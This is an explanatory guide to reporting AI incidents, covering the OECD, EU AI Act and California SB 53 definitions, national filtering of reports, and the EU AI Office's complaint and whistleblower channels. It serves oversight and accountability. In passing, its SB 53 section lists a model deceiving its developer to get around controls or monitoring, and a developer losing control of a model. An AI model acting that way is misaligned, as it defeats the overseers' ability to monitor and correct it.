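# Reporting AI incidents to international bodies without going through national authorities

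## What counts as an AI incident and who receives reports of one

Put simply, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm. Governments, research groups and volunteers collect reports of these events, much as aviation authorities collect reports of accidents, because a failure is easier to prevent once someone has described and explained it. AI products cross borders easily, but most of the offices that take reports answer to a single government.

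Suppose a digital-rights group in Kenya gathers forty conversations in which a companion chatbot built by a California company encouraged teenagers in Brazil to hurt themselves. The group can write to the company, to a consumer-protection office in Brazil, or to the state of California, which runs a reporting portal. It may also want to warn an international body, an organisation set up by several states, so that authorities in other countries where the chatbot is sold hear about it. Whether that works depends on what the body counts as an incident and whether it accepts reports from third parties, the usual term for people who neither make nor deploy the system and do not work for a government.

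### Harm, hazard and near miss

Most discussions start from a definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a policy paper of 2024, separates actual harms, which it calls incidents, from potential dangers, which it calls hazards. Experts and officials spent more than 18 months on the wording, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article that accompanied the paper. They settled on "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

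- injury or other harm to the health of one or more people
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The chatbot case fits the definition because self-harm is an injury. Indirect causes count, so the Kenyan group need not show that the chatbot was the only cause. The group could also present its forty conversations as one "series of events", but there is no agreed way to count harm that one model causes to many people, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

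A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a tester might find that the chatbot drops its safety rules after an hour of conversation. The OECD grades hazards as well as incidents by severity. techUK, a trade association for British technology firms, reproduces the OECD's wording for the more serious kind of hazard, which "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". A near miss is narrower than a hazard, because something has already gone wrong and almost caused harm, but luck or an alert person prevented it, as when a parent reads the messages in time and takes the phone away.

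The distinction between actual and potential harm matters to outsiders because researchers often find a flaw before it has hurt anyone, and recipients differ on whether they accept such reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts events that nearly caused harm. Older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

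The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "serious incident" more narrowly than the OECD defines an incident. Harm to a person's health must be serious or fatal, whereas the OECD counts any harm to health. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and damage to property or the environment must be serious. Violations of rights count only if they infringe obligations under EU law. The Act excludes hazards, near misses and harm to communities. A teenager's hospital admission would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether months of distress would.

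California's definition is narrower again, and differently shaped. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers only "frontier" models, those whose developers used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results
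- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

To count as a "catastrophic risk," a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also have one of the listed causes: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that no human meaningfully supervises, or a model's escape from control. Harm to individual teenagers, in separate conversations with a product working more or less as sold, almost certainly falls outside this definition. California does go further than the EU in one respect, because deception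 by a model can be reportable before anyone is injured. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has since adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk in its RAISE Act, replacing an earlier version based on 100 deaths or serious injuries.

There is a reasonable case for narrow definitions, because every extra report takes up the sender's time and the recipient's staff, especially if a person has to read each one. The counterargument is that some harms look trivial individually but become severe in aggregate, so a threshold set for single events will miss them. The chatbot case fits that pattern. It is an incident under the OECD's definition but may well not be reportable under either law.

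### Who has to report, and by when

Legal duties to report fall on companies, which mostly report to national or state authorities. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to inform the market surveillance authority, a national regulator of product safety, in the member state where the incident occurred. An incident in Brazil therefore does not have to be reported in Europe, even if Europeans use the same product. The legal category "high-risk" covers AI in uses such as hiring or education and in regulated products such as medical devices, but probably not companion chatbots.

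| Law and situation | Who reports | Recipient | Latest time after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, a death | Same | Same | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" harming people in several member states | Same | Same | 2 days |
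| SB 53, critical safety incident | Frontier developer | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The EU reporting periods are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

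Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package postponed the core rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It left Article 73's date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to pass on news of serious incidents. The most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but has little or nothing to apply to until December 2027. Another amendment supports that reading, since it means the Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers cited the late establishment of national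 authorities as one reason for the delay.

The same package changed who receives reports from some companies. The provider of a high-risk system will usually report to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, if the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then informs the national authority, which reverses the usual order. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Omnibus does not change that duty, because it does not depend on the high-risk category.

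California has not delayed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Unusually, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), also invites members of the public to report critical safety incidents in confidence through the same portal as developers. A report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The statute's reporting provision does not limit "a member of the public" to Californians, so the Kenyan group could try to file a report.

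Under California's statute, the office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. The office or the state's Attorney General may then send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. The statute does not list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that start in 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so an outsider could file a sound report and never learn what happened to it.

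Companies that must report incidents can report only those they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though this figure covers all human reporters and does not show how many were outsiders. They also argue that where harm is diffuse, the developer may have no way to detect it, and discovery then depends entirely on the people affected. In its 2024 paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that governments combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and an easily accessible channel for citizens, because each has gaps on its own. In health care, for example, CSET found that reliance on voluntary reporting had left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

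### What AI safety institutes do

AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI, develop ways of measuring its risks and advise officials. Most are not regulators, though they may look like the obvious place to send evidence about a dangerous model. The UK founded the first in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that year.

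As their governments first announced them, none of the four institutes had a duty to accept incident reports from outsiders, log them or forward them abroad. The British government described its institute as a body for evaluation, research and voluntary information exchange, and said it was not a regulator. The American centre is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Japan's institute works on evaluation methods and standards, and Singapore's, at Nanyang Technological University, concentrates on research. Staff may well read an unsolicited message and act on it, but the sender is not entitled to a review or a reply. Remits in this field change quickly, as the new names suggest, so a group should check an institute's current terms before relying on it.

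The reporting laws also name recipients other than the institutes. Article 73 sends reports to market surveillance authorities, and SB 53 sends them to an emergency-management office. In practice, the official who decides whether to pass a report on will more often work for a regulator or a state agency than for an institute, although the institutes do exchange technical work through an international network.

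### The paths a report can take

A recipient's legal standing determines what it can do with a report. International bodies such as the OECD, the World Health Organization or a United Nations panel can publish, advise and bring governments together, but they generally cannot give orders to a company. A supranational body can apply law directly inside its member states. The main example for AI is the AI Office, which can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines in relation to the systems it supervises. Non-governmental recipients have no such powers, but they are much easier to report to. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar public collection, both accept submissions from anyone.

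On a national-only path, a report reaches only one government. California's portal is national-only in the sense that its statute provides for passing reports on only within the United States. Proposals for new schemes often take the same approach. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security*, would have developers notify a single government agency within 24 hours, and mentions reports from consumers and downstream developers only in a footnote, as a possible addition.

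A national-first path also begins with a government, which then passes the information up. Article 73 strictly requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, so on paper they cannot withhold one. Where the law has no such clause, the authority can decide whether to pass the information on.

On a direct path, a third party reports to an international or supranational body without going through a national authority. The amended AI Act provides something close to this, because the AI Office may use its powers after receiving a complaint about a system it supervises. A separate rule sends some companies' reports to the AI Office first, but it doesn't help third parties.

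The remaining path is for the outsider to publish the evidence and for an international body to find it. On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD describes a monitor that tracks incidents reported in the press, and acknowledges that incidents in the media and academic publications are likely to be a small subset of the total. The Kenyan group would need a newspaper to cover the incident before the monitor could register it. This path may matter somewhat more in Europe, where the European Commission says it seeks to align its approach to Article 73 with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework.

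Direct channels for reporting AI incidents to an international body exist mainly in the European Union, where they cover only the models and systems that the AI Office supervises. Elsewhere, an outsider has to use channels built for other purposes, such as the United Nations' human rights procedures, or publish an account of the incident and hope that someone follows up.

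## When a national authority's filter loses information

An outsider with evidence of an AI incident first has to decide whether reporting it to a national authority is enough. It often is, because an international body has little to add when a regulator takes the report, investigates and warns its counterparts abroad. But national authorities sometimes lose reports, usually for ordinary reasons such as a gap in the law or an unfilled post, and sometimes because a government doesn't want other countries to learn about the problem. Both kinds of loss count as filtering, which means the loss, delay or alteration of a report before it reaches an international body.

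Reporters can identify some of these causes before they file, because laws and lists of authorities are public, but others become clear only from how an authority responds. The Kenyan group with its forty chatbot conversations could face several of them at once.

### Authorities without a mandate or staff

If no law requires an office to examine a report, it can properly ignore it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied how common this is across the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Australia to the United Arab Emirates. They chose jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four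 subjects, including serious-incident reporting. They worked from the original texts, with language models helping to extract most of the entries, and recorded a "confirmed absence" only when they had completed a search and found nothing.

Eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own either, but EU law applies there directly. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty in force for providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The full sample contains 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for not reporting.

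Schwab and colleagues studied written law and did not observe whether anyone sends reports or acts on them. They left out defence and near misses. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so eight in twenty is not a worldwide estimate. They also counted duties to report, which do not show whether an authority would consider a report from an outsider. An official in Canada might read a rights group's letter carefully, while an authority with a strict reporting law might accept reports only from companies.

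Kenya and Brazil are not among the eight, but neither would help much in the chatbot case. Kenya appears in the count because its government promised a reporting channel in its national AI strategy, but it has not yet set one up. Brazil has a binding 72-hour rule, but it covers generative AI in the courts. Brazil's general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years.

Elsewhere, governments have often added AI to their existing reporting schemes for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. This saves time, and firms already know the procedure, but the old reporting criteria still apply. If a chatbot leaks no personal data, causes no outage and moves no suspicious money, the firm may not have to report injuries it causes, however serious. South Korea has a general AI statute, but the country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidance for financial companies.

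An outsider can recognise a missing mandate by checking for the four elements that Schwab and colleagues treat as a chain: a named recipient, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Third parties also need wording that lets someone other than the company file. If that wording is missing, the outsider can ask the authority in writing which provision allows it to examine the report. An acknowledgement that cites no provision is a fairly clear sign that the authority has no mandate to do so.

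Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

In other places, a mandate exists but there is no staff to carry it out. The AI Act gave EU member states until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 states had designated both. Twelve had appointed one, announced a choice or had legislation pending, and six had designated neither. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had counted only eight states on the Commission's list of national contact points. Some governments have probably filled these gaps since. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities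 under AI Act*, the Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against a state that missed the deadline, but this does not help someone who needs to file a report this week.

A country's absence from the Commission's list is the easiest warning sign to check. Thin staffing is harder to see from outside. Signs of adequate staffing include a named team, a published count of reports received, and an acknowledgement that refers to the report's contents instead of only confirming its arrival.

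### Thresholds set for one country

A national authority may have the power and staff to act on a report and still set it aside because the harm looks too small. Governments usually set thresholds according to what they consider serious on their own territory. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage also apply only to a single incident.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines what such rules miss. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, applies them to ten incidents, and compares the results with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Both laws assess incidents one at a time. In the paper's example, a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds.

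Two of the ten cases qualified for escalation only when the researchers treated incidents with a common root cause as a cluster. In one, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Any one image might rate as moderate harm, and only the total looks severe. The other was psychological harm from chatbots, for which Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Even with clustering, the result rested partly on judgement, because neither case reached the required severity in any one category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Ten cases scored by the people who wrote the criteria can reveal a gap in the rules, but they can't show how many incidents fall into it.

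National borders make the problem worse. Suppose twelve countries each receive four similar reports about the same chatbot, and each national authority passes a matter on only when it has ten reports. Together they have 48 reports, nearly five times the threshold, but each authority correctly follows its own rule without knowing about the other 44. As a result, no international body sees any of the reports.

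Lowering the threshold to four would bring in all 48 reports, but also every other cluster of four, many of them coincidental. It would be less work for authorities to exchange counts by product and type of harm, and send the evidence only when the combined count is high. A direct route could also work if enough people used it. If a quarter of the 48 reporters also wrote to the same international body, that body would receive twelve reports, above the threshold of ten.

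The recipient would still have to notice that the twelve belonged together. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that patterns across companies become visible only with shared definitions, compatible formats and agreements to share data. Someone also has to remove duplicates, since a parent, a school and a newspaper might all report the same teenager's case.

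The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance offer a partial precedent. They require each financial firm to group technical incidents that share a root cause, but only its own incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent for AI in their sample. Every reporting duty requires one company or public body to describe what lies within its own control, and no institution is responsible for combining the reports. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a harm visible only in aggregate "has no addressee anywhere in the sample". That includes the EU, where the AI Office receives each provider's reports separately. Reporting directly to an international body therefore does not solve the aggregation problem if that body handles each report in isolation.

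Outsiders can spot this kind of loss by reading the national threshold and then looking for similar cases abroad, since national thresholds miss harms that produce only a few cases in each of several countries. Warning signs include the phrase "single incident", a minimum number of victims, and a rule that the harm must have occurred inside the country. The Kenyan group could search public databases for the same chatbot and ask partner organisations in countries such as Mexico and India whether they have records of similar conversations.

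### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Confidentiality can hide a report from the people who would know what to do with it. California law keeps incident reports out of public view. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an annual summary will go to the Legislature and cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. But the Legislature made reviewing the public's reports optional, so any that the office does not review might be missing from the summary too.

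Secrecy can be justified, because publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it could help an attacker, and witnesses may need protection. But secrecy also hides other failures, because someone who hears nothing back can't tell whether an investigator is working on the report or nobody has read it. Before filing, an outsider can check whether the law provides for a reference number, a decision within a stated time and a notice of the outcome. They can also check whether the law lists any foreign or international body among those with whom the authority may share a report. If it doesn't, even a sympathetic official may be unable to pass anything on.

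An authority may also hesitate because its government wants the company to succeed, though the evidence for this is mostly about incentives. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's preference for sector-by-sector rules reflected a priority on commercialising AI. That priority may explain a light regime, but it does not show that anyone buried a report. The Future of Life Institute reports that Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development both the market surveillance authority and the single contact point, which suggests that one office may have to promote business and police it. This does not prove bias, and the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially.

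Most of the signs are on the public record: state shareholdings, subsidies, large government contracts, and a regulator whose head reports to the industry ministry. Where the records allow it, comparing the case with how the authority treated a foreign company with a similar fault is more informative.

The conflict is sharpest when the state itself ran the system. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." The EU AI Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI statute exempts systems used solely for defence or national security. Gomez and colleagues included the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets among their ten cases. They proposed no exemptions of their own but deferred to those in existing law, so they had to discard the case before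 weighing the harm. Schwab and colleagues avoided this area because governments often don't publish these rules, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

The problem is milder with civilian agencies. In Brazil's courts and in Japanese government procurement, public bodies report AI incidents to another part of the same state. This creates a record, but it doesn't make them answerable to anyone outside the government. An outsider should find out who bought the system, who operated it, and whether the body receiving the report answers to the same minister as the buyer or operator. If it does, the reporter has good reason to take legal advice before filing anything domestically.

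### Delay

A report can also arrive too late to matter. At its peak rate, Grok produced roughly 160,000 images a day, so a regulator that took two weeks to respond could do little for the people in the first day's images. Similarly, late official notice of SARS gave the disease time to spread.

Only six of the 27 reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues found set a definite deadline, the shortest being six hours in Indian cybersecurity guidance. The others either give no time limit or use words such as "promptly", which don't establish when a report is late. These deadlines apply to the person who has to report and don't cover how quickly the recipient must read the report and pass it on. California's statute, for example, sets no deadline for deciding whether to review a report from the public.

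The reporter can ask on the day of filing when to expect a decision, and choose how long to wait based on the harm. A few days without a substantive reply is too long if the harm is spreading, but a couple of months may be reasonable for a discriminatory hiring tool that the company has withdrawn.

### How much a second route adds

A small model helps to show when a direct route is worth the trouble. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Imagine 100 reports that an international body ought to see. A national authority accepts a report with probability 0.8, judges an accepted report serious with probability 0.6, and forwards a serious one with probability 0.5. The chance of passing all three steps is:

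0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

The authority passes on 24 of the 100 reports. It turns away 20 at the start, judges 32 not serious enough, and holds back 24 that it considers serious.

Adding a direct route that succeeds 36% of the time raises the share of reports that arrive from 24% to about 51%, if the two routes fail independently. Independence means that a failure on one route doesn't change the chance of a failure on the other, so both fail with probability 0.76 × 0.64, or about 0.49. If *n* is the national route's success rate and *d* is the direct route's, the gain from adding the direct route is *d* × (1 − *n*). The gain is the full 36 percentage points when there is no working national authority, but less than four when the authority forwards 90% of reports.

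| Arrangement | Share of reports that arrive |
|---|---|
| National route alone | 24% |
| National route, with a duty to forward every report judged serious | 48% |
| Both routes, failing independently | about 51% |
| Both routes, with as much overlap as possible | 36% |
| Both routes, but only the national authority can verify direct reports | 24% |

In this example, a duty to forward reports, similar to the one in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, achieves almost as much as a new channel. But it doesn't help with the 52 reports that the authority rejects or underrates, and it works only if the authority complies.

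Assuming that the two routes are independent is also generous, because a report with poor screenshots and no dates will probably fail on both. If every report that succeeds nationally would also have succeeded directly, the combined total is only 36%. But when an authority rejects good reports for reasons that don't concern an international body, such as its own lack of a mandate, different reports succeed on each route and the total could reach 60%.

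The direct route loses its entire advantage if the international body cannot check reports itself and the national authority confirms only those it would have forwarded anyway. The direct route can then succeed only with those 24 reports, so its success rate falls to at most 24%, from the 36% that was possible when the body could reach its own conclusions. The international body still receives the other 76 reports, but it cannot act on them.

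For that reason, outsiders should consider what they can prove before deciding whom to tell. Anyone with an account can try to reproduce the chatbot's behaviour, and families in Brazil can confirm that a conversation took place, so the Kenyan group's evidence would be fairly convincing without official help. A claim that a welfare ministry's internal system wrongly cut off payments is harder to check from abroad, unless the group has documents or several people willing to speak.

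### What national authorities do better

One reason to keep a national authority in the reporting path is that it can obtain evidence. Developers usually see a hazard first, and a regulator with the right powers can require them to hand over logs, while an outsider can only ask. In the EU, the national bodies that protect fundamental rights may demand documents that companies keep under the AI Act, if they need them for their work. All 27 member states have named these bodies, so a rights group has someone to approach even in a country without a market surveillance authority. But the power applies to high-risk systems, so the postponement of the core high-risk rules limits its use for now.

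Governments also hold information that nobody can safely send to an open inbox. Gomez and Machado describe state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems. National intelligence services and investigative journalists found them. The journalists' role supports accepting reports from outside government, but a body that receives reports only from civil society would miss whatever the intelligence services know.

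Local knowledge matters a good deal. Deciding whether a chatbot broke Brazilian child-protection law requires knowing that law, and a national office may be able to fix the problem without help from abroad. In Chile, according to an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. An international panel would struggle to bring about the same change by publishing a finding.

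Unverified reports can also add noise. One of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues studied was an alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, which Indian authorities disrupted. The researchers considered whether AI had helped, but discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that it did and the accused already knew some toxicology. A volunteer working from headlines might easily have reported it as AI-assisted terrorism.

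Another invented example shows how much work a filter can save. Suppose people file 10,000 reports in a year and 100 of them matter. An international body that takes everything reads 100 reports for each important one. If national authorities forward 24% of the important reports and 2% of the others, the body receives 222 reports, including 24 important ones, and reads about nine for each. A small secretariat could manage that, but it would never see the other 76 important reports.

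These are strong reasons to involve a national authority, but most concern its role in investigating and don't require it to control who else knows about the incident. A regulator can still demand a company's logs if an international body has a copy of the original report. The exceptions are classified material and flaws that criminals could exploit before they are fixed, because sharing these more widely may cause harm. Otherwise, bypassing the authority usually means sending the report to an international body as well as to the authority. Leaving the authority out makes sense mainly when it is implicated or when contacting it would put someone in danger.

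A direct report is likely to matter when:

- no national office has both the power and the staff to examine the evidence
- similar harm appears in several countries but stays below the threshold in each
- the government ran the system, bought it or has a stake in the company
- the harm is spreading faster than the authority can be expected to act

It is unlikely to add much when:

- the authority has a duty to forward the report and a record of doing so
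- the harm and the remedy both lie within one country
- only the national authority can obtain the proof, or the international body would send the report straight back to it for checking

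## Filing with the European AI Office

The AI Office is the closest thing to a working direct route, because outsiders can write to this supranational body without going through a national regulator, and it has the power to act on what they send. National authorities still hear about much of its work. For instance, when the AI Office demands information from a company, it sends a copy of the demand to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. But that authority cannot veto the case.

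Outsiders can approach the AI Office through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and, indirectly, a panel of scientists. These routes differ widely in who may file and what they may file about. Much depends on whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the product.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75(1) of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office "exclusive competence" over some AI systems, which means that only the Office, and not national authorities, enforces the Act against their providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal title of the Digital Omnibus, changed which systems qualify. The Office's exclusive competence now covers systems that come from the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they run on, and systems that form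 all or part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the model behind it. It would not supervise a tutoring app from a Polish start-up that licenses the same model, so a complaint about the app belongs with a national authority, even if the app gives a pupil the same dangerous answer as ChatGPT. If a designated platform built the tutor into its own service, the AI Office would supervise it. PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry, lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among the designated services.

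National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of AI system even when the same company made both the model and the system. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also include some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. PPC Land noticed that the Commission's complaint form omits this last group, so a filer should check the regulation as well as the form.

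The AI Office's authority is also limited to providers in most cases. If an employer misuses ChatGPT to screen job applicants, a complaint about the employer goes to a national authority, because the employer is a deployer and a separate company from the provider.

### The Complaint Tool

Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that consumers, companies and public interest organisations can use the Commission's online form to do this. They need no professional connection to the provider, and Article 85 does not require them to live in the EU. However, PPC Land reports that the AI Office asks for identification partly to assess whether a person is entitled to complain.

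Filers must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission does not accept anonymous complaints through this tool, but it promises to keep the complaints it receives confidential.

A complaint has to allege an infringement, not just describe an incident. A filer who reports that a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to hurt herself must also say which rule the company broke and how the evidence shows it. This is harder while the core rules for high-risk systems are on hold. The rules already in force include Article 5, which bans, among other things, systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are talking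 to an AI, unless this is obvious. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 will also ban systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The focus on infringements excludes serious harm that involves no breach of the Act. But it also allows some reports that an incident scheme would reject, because a company can break a rule before anyone is hurt. For example, a researcher who finds that a companion chatbot insists it is human could complain without showing that anyone had been harmed.

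After filing, the complainant receives a reference number. The AI Office will tell the complainant if the complaint is outside its remit. It may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or a body that protects fundamental rights, but only if the complainant agreed beforehand. If the complaint is within its remit, the AI Office can question the company and inspect its premises even before it opens a formal investigation.

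Under the amended Act, the AI Office "may" use these powers after a complaint, but it does not have to, and the Act sets no deadline for the decision. But when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, the Office must answer within four months, with reasons if it declines, and give regular updates if it goes ahead. A civil society group could therefore complain directly and also try to persuade a national authority to make a request. The authority would need well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement, which the group's evidence might supply.

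A company under investigation may eventually learn who complained, because it has a right to see the AI Office's file, subject to terms that protect confidential information.

### The Whistleblower Tool

The Commission opened its Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). It is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model, or of a system that the AI Office supervises. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and board members in this group. A researcher hired by a developer to test a model would probably qualify, but one who tested the public version without a contract probably would not.

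This is the only one of the filing tools that accepts anonymous reports. The whistleblower can send documents, follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. The AI Office has committed to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. It aims to give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

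Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, helps people inside AI companies find legal advice, and it had some input into the channel's policies. It thought the safeguards looked promising but said it could not verify them in practice.

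The tool is also less strict than the complaint form about what people can report. When the Commission launched the tool, it invited information on possible breaches and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". It now describes the subject as "harmful practices or other violations". An insider who knows about a dangerous incident but can't say which article it breaks therefore has a better chance of being heard than an outsider with the same evidence.

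The law now protects many of these people from retaliation, such as dismissal. Since 2 August 2026, reports about breaches of the AI Act have fallen explicitly under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among those covered, as well as employees. Whistleblowers do not need proof, only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it.

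Before August, confidentiality was the main safeguard. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that staff who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a possible breach had no legal protection from their employer's response. AIWI disagreed in part, because the directive already covered product safety laws and it considers the AI Act to be one. That argument could still matter to someone who lost a job for reporting last winter.

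The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, so it does not help a civil society group that has only observed a chatbot's behavior. AIWI notes that people whose contracts are not governed by EU law can use the tool but lack EU protection against retaliation.

### The channel for downstream providers

A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, usually one it licenses from someone else. Article 89(2) lets such a company complain that the model's provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists those duties. All providers must keep technical documentation, give certain information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers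 of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

The company fills in a form, signs it and sends it by email. It has to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and include enough information for the Commission to assess it. It receives a reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible.

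Companies have some reason to hesitate, because they cannot file anonymously and may be accusing a supplier they depend on. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for ten years after it closes the file, and that the party complained about can get access to the file to defend itself.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office also takes warnings from a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission has recruited 60 of them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk.

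The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but at least half the panel plus one, or 31 of the 60, must vote to issue it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once it has a complete alert. The Office can demand documents from the model's provider, evaluate the model or require changes.

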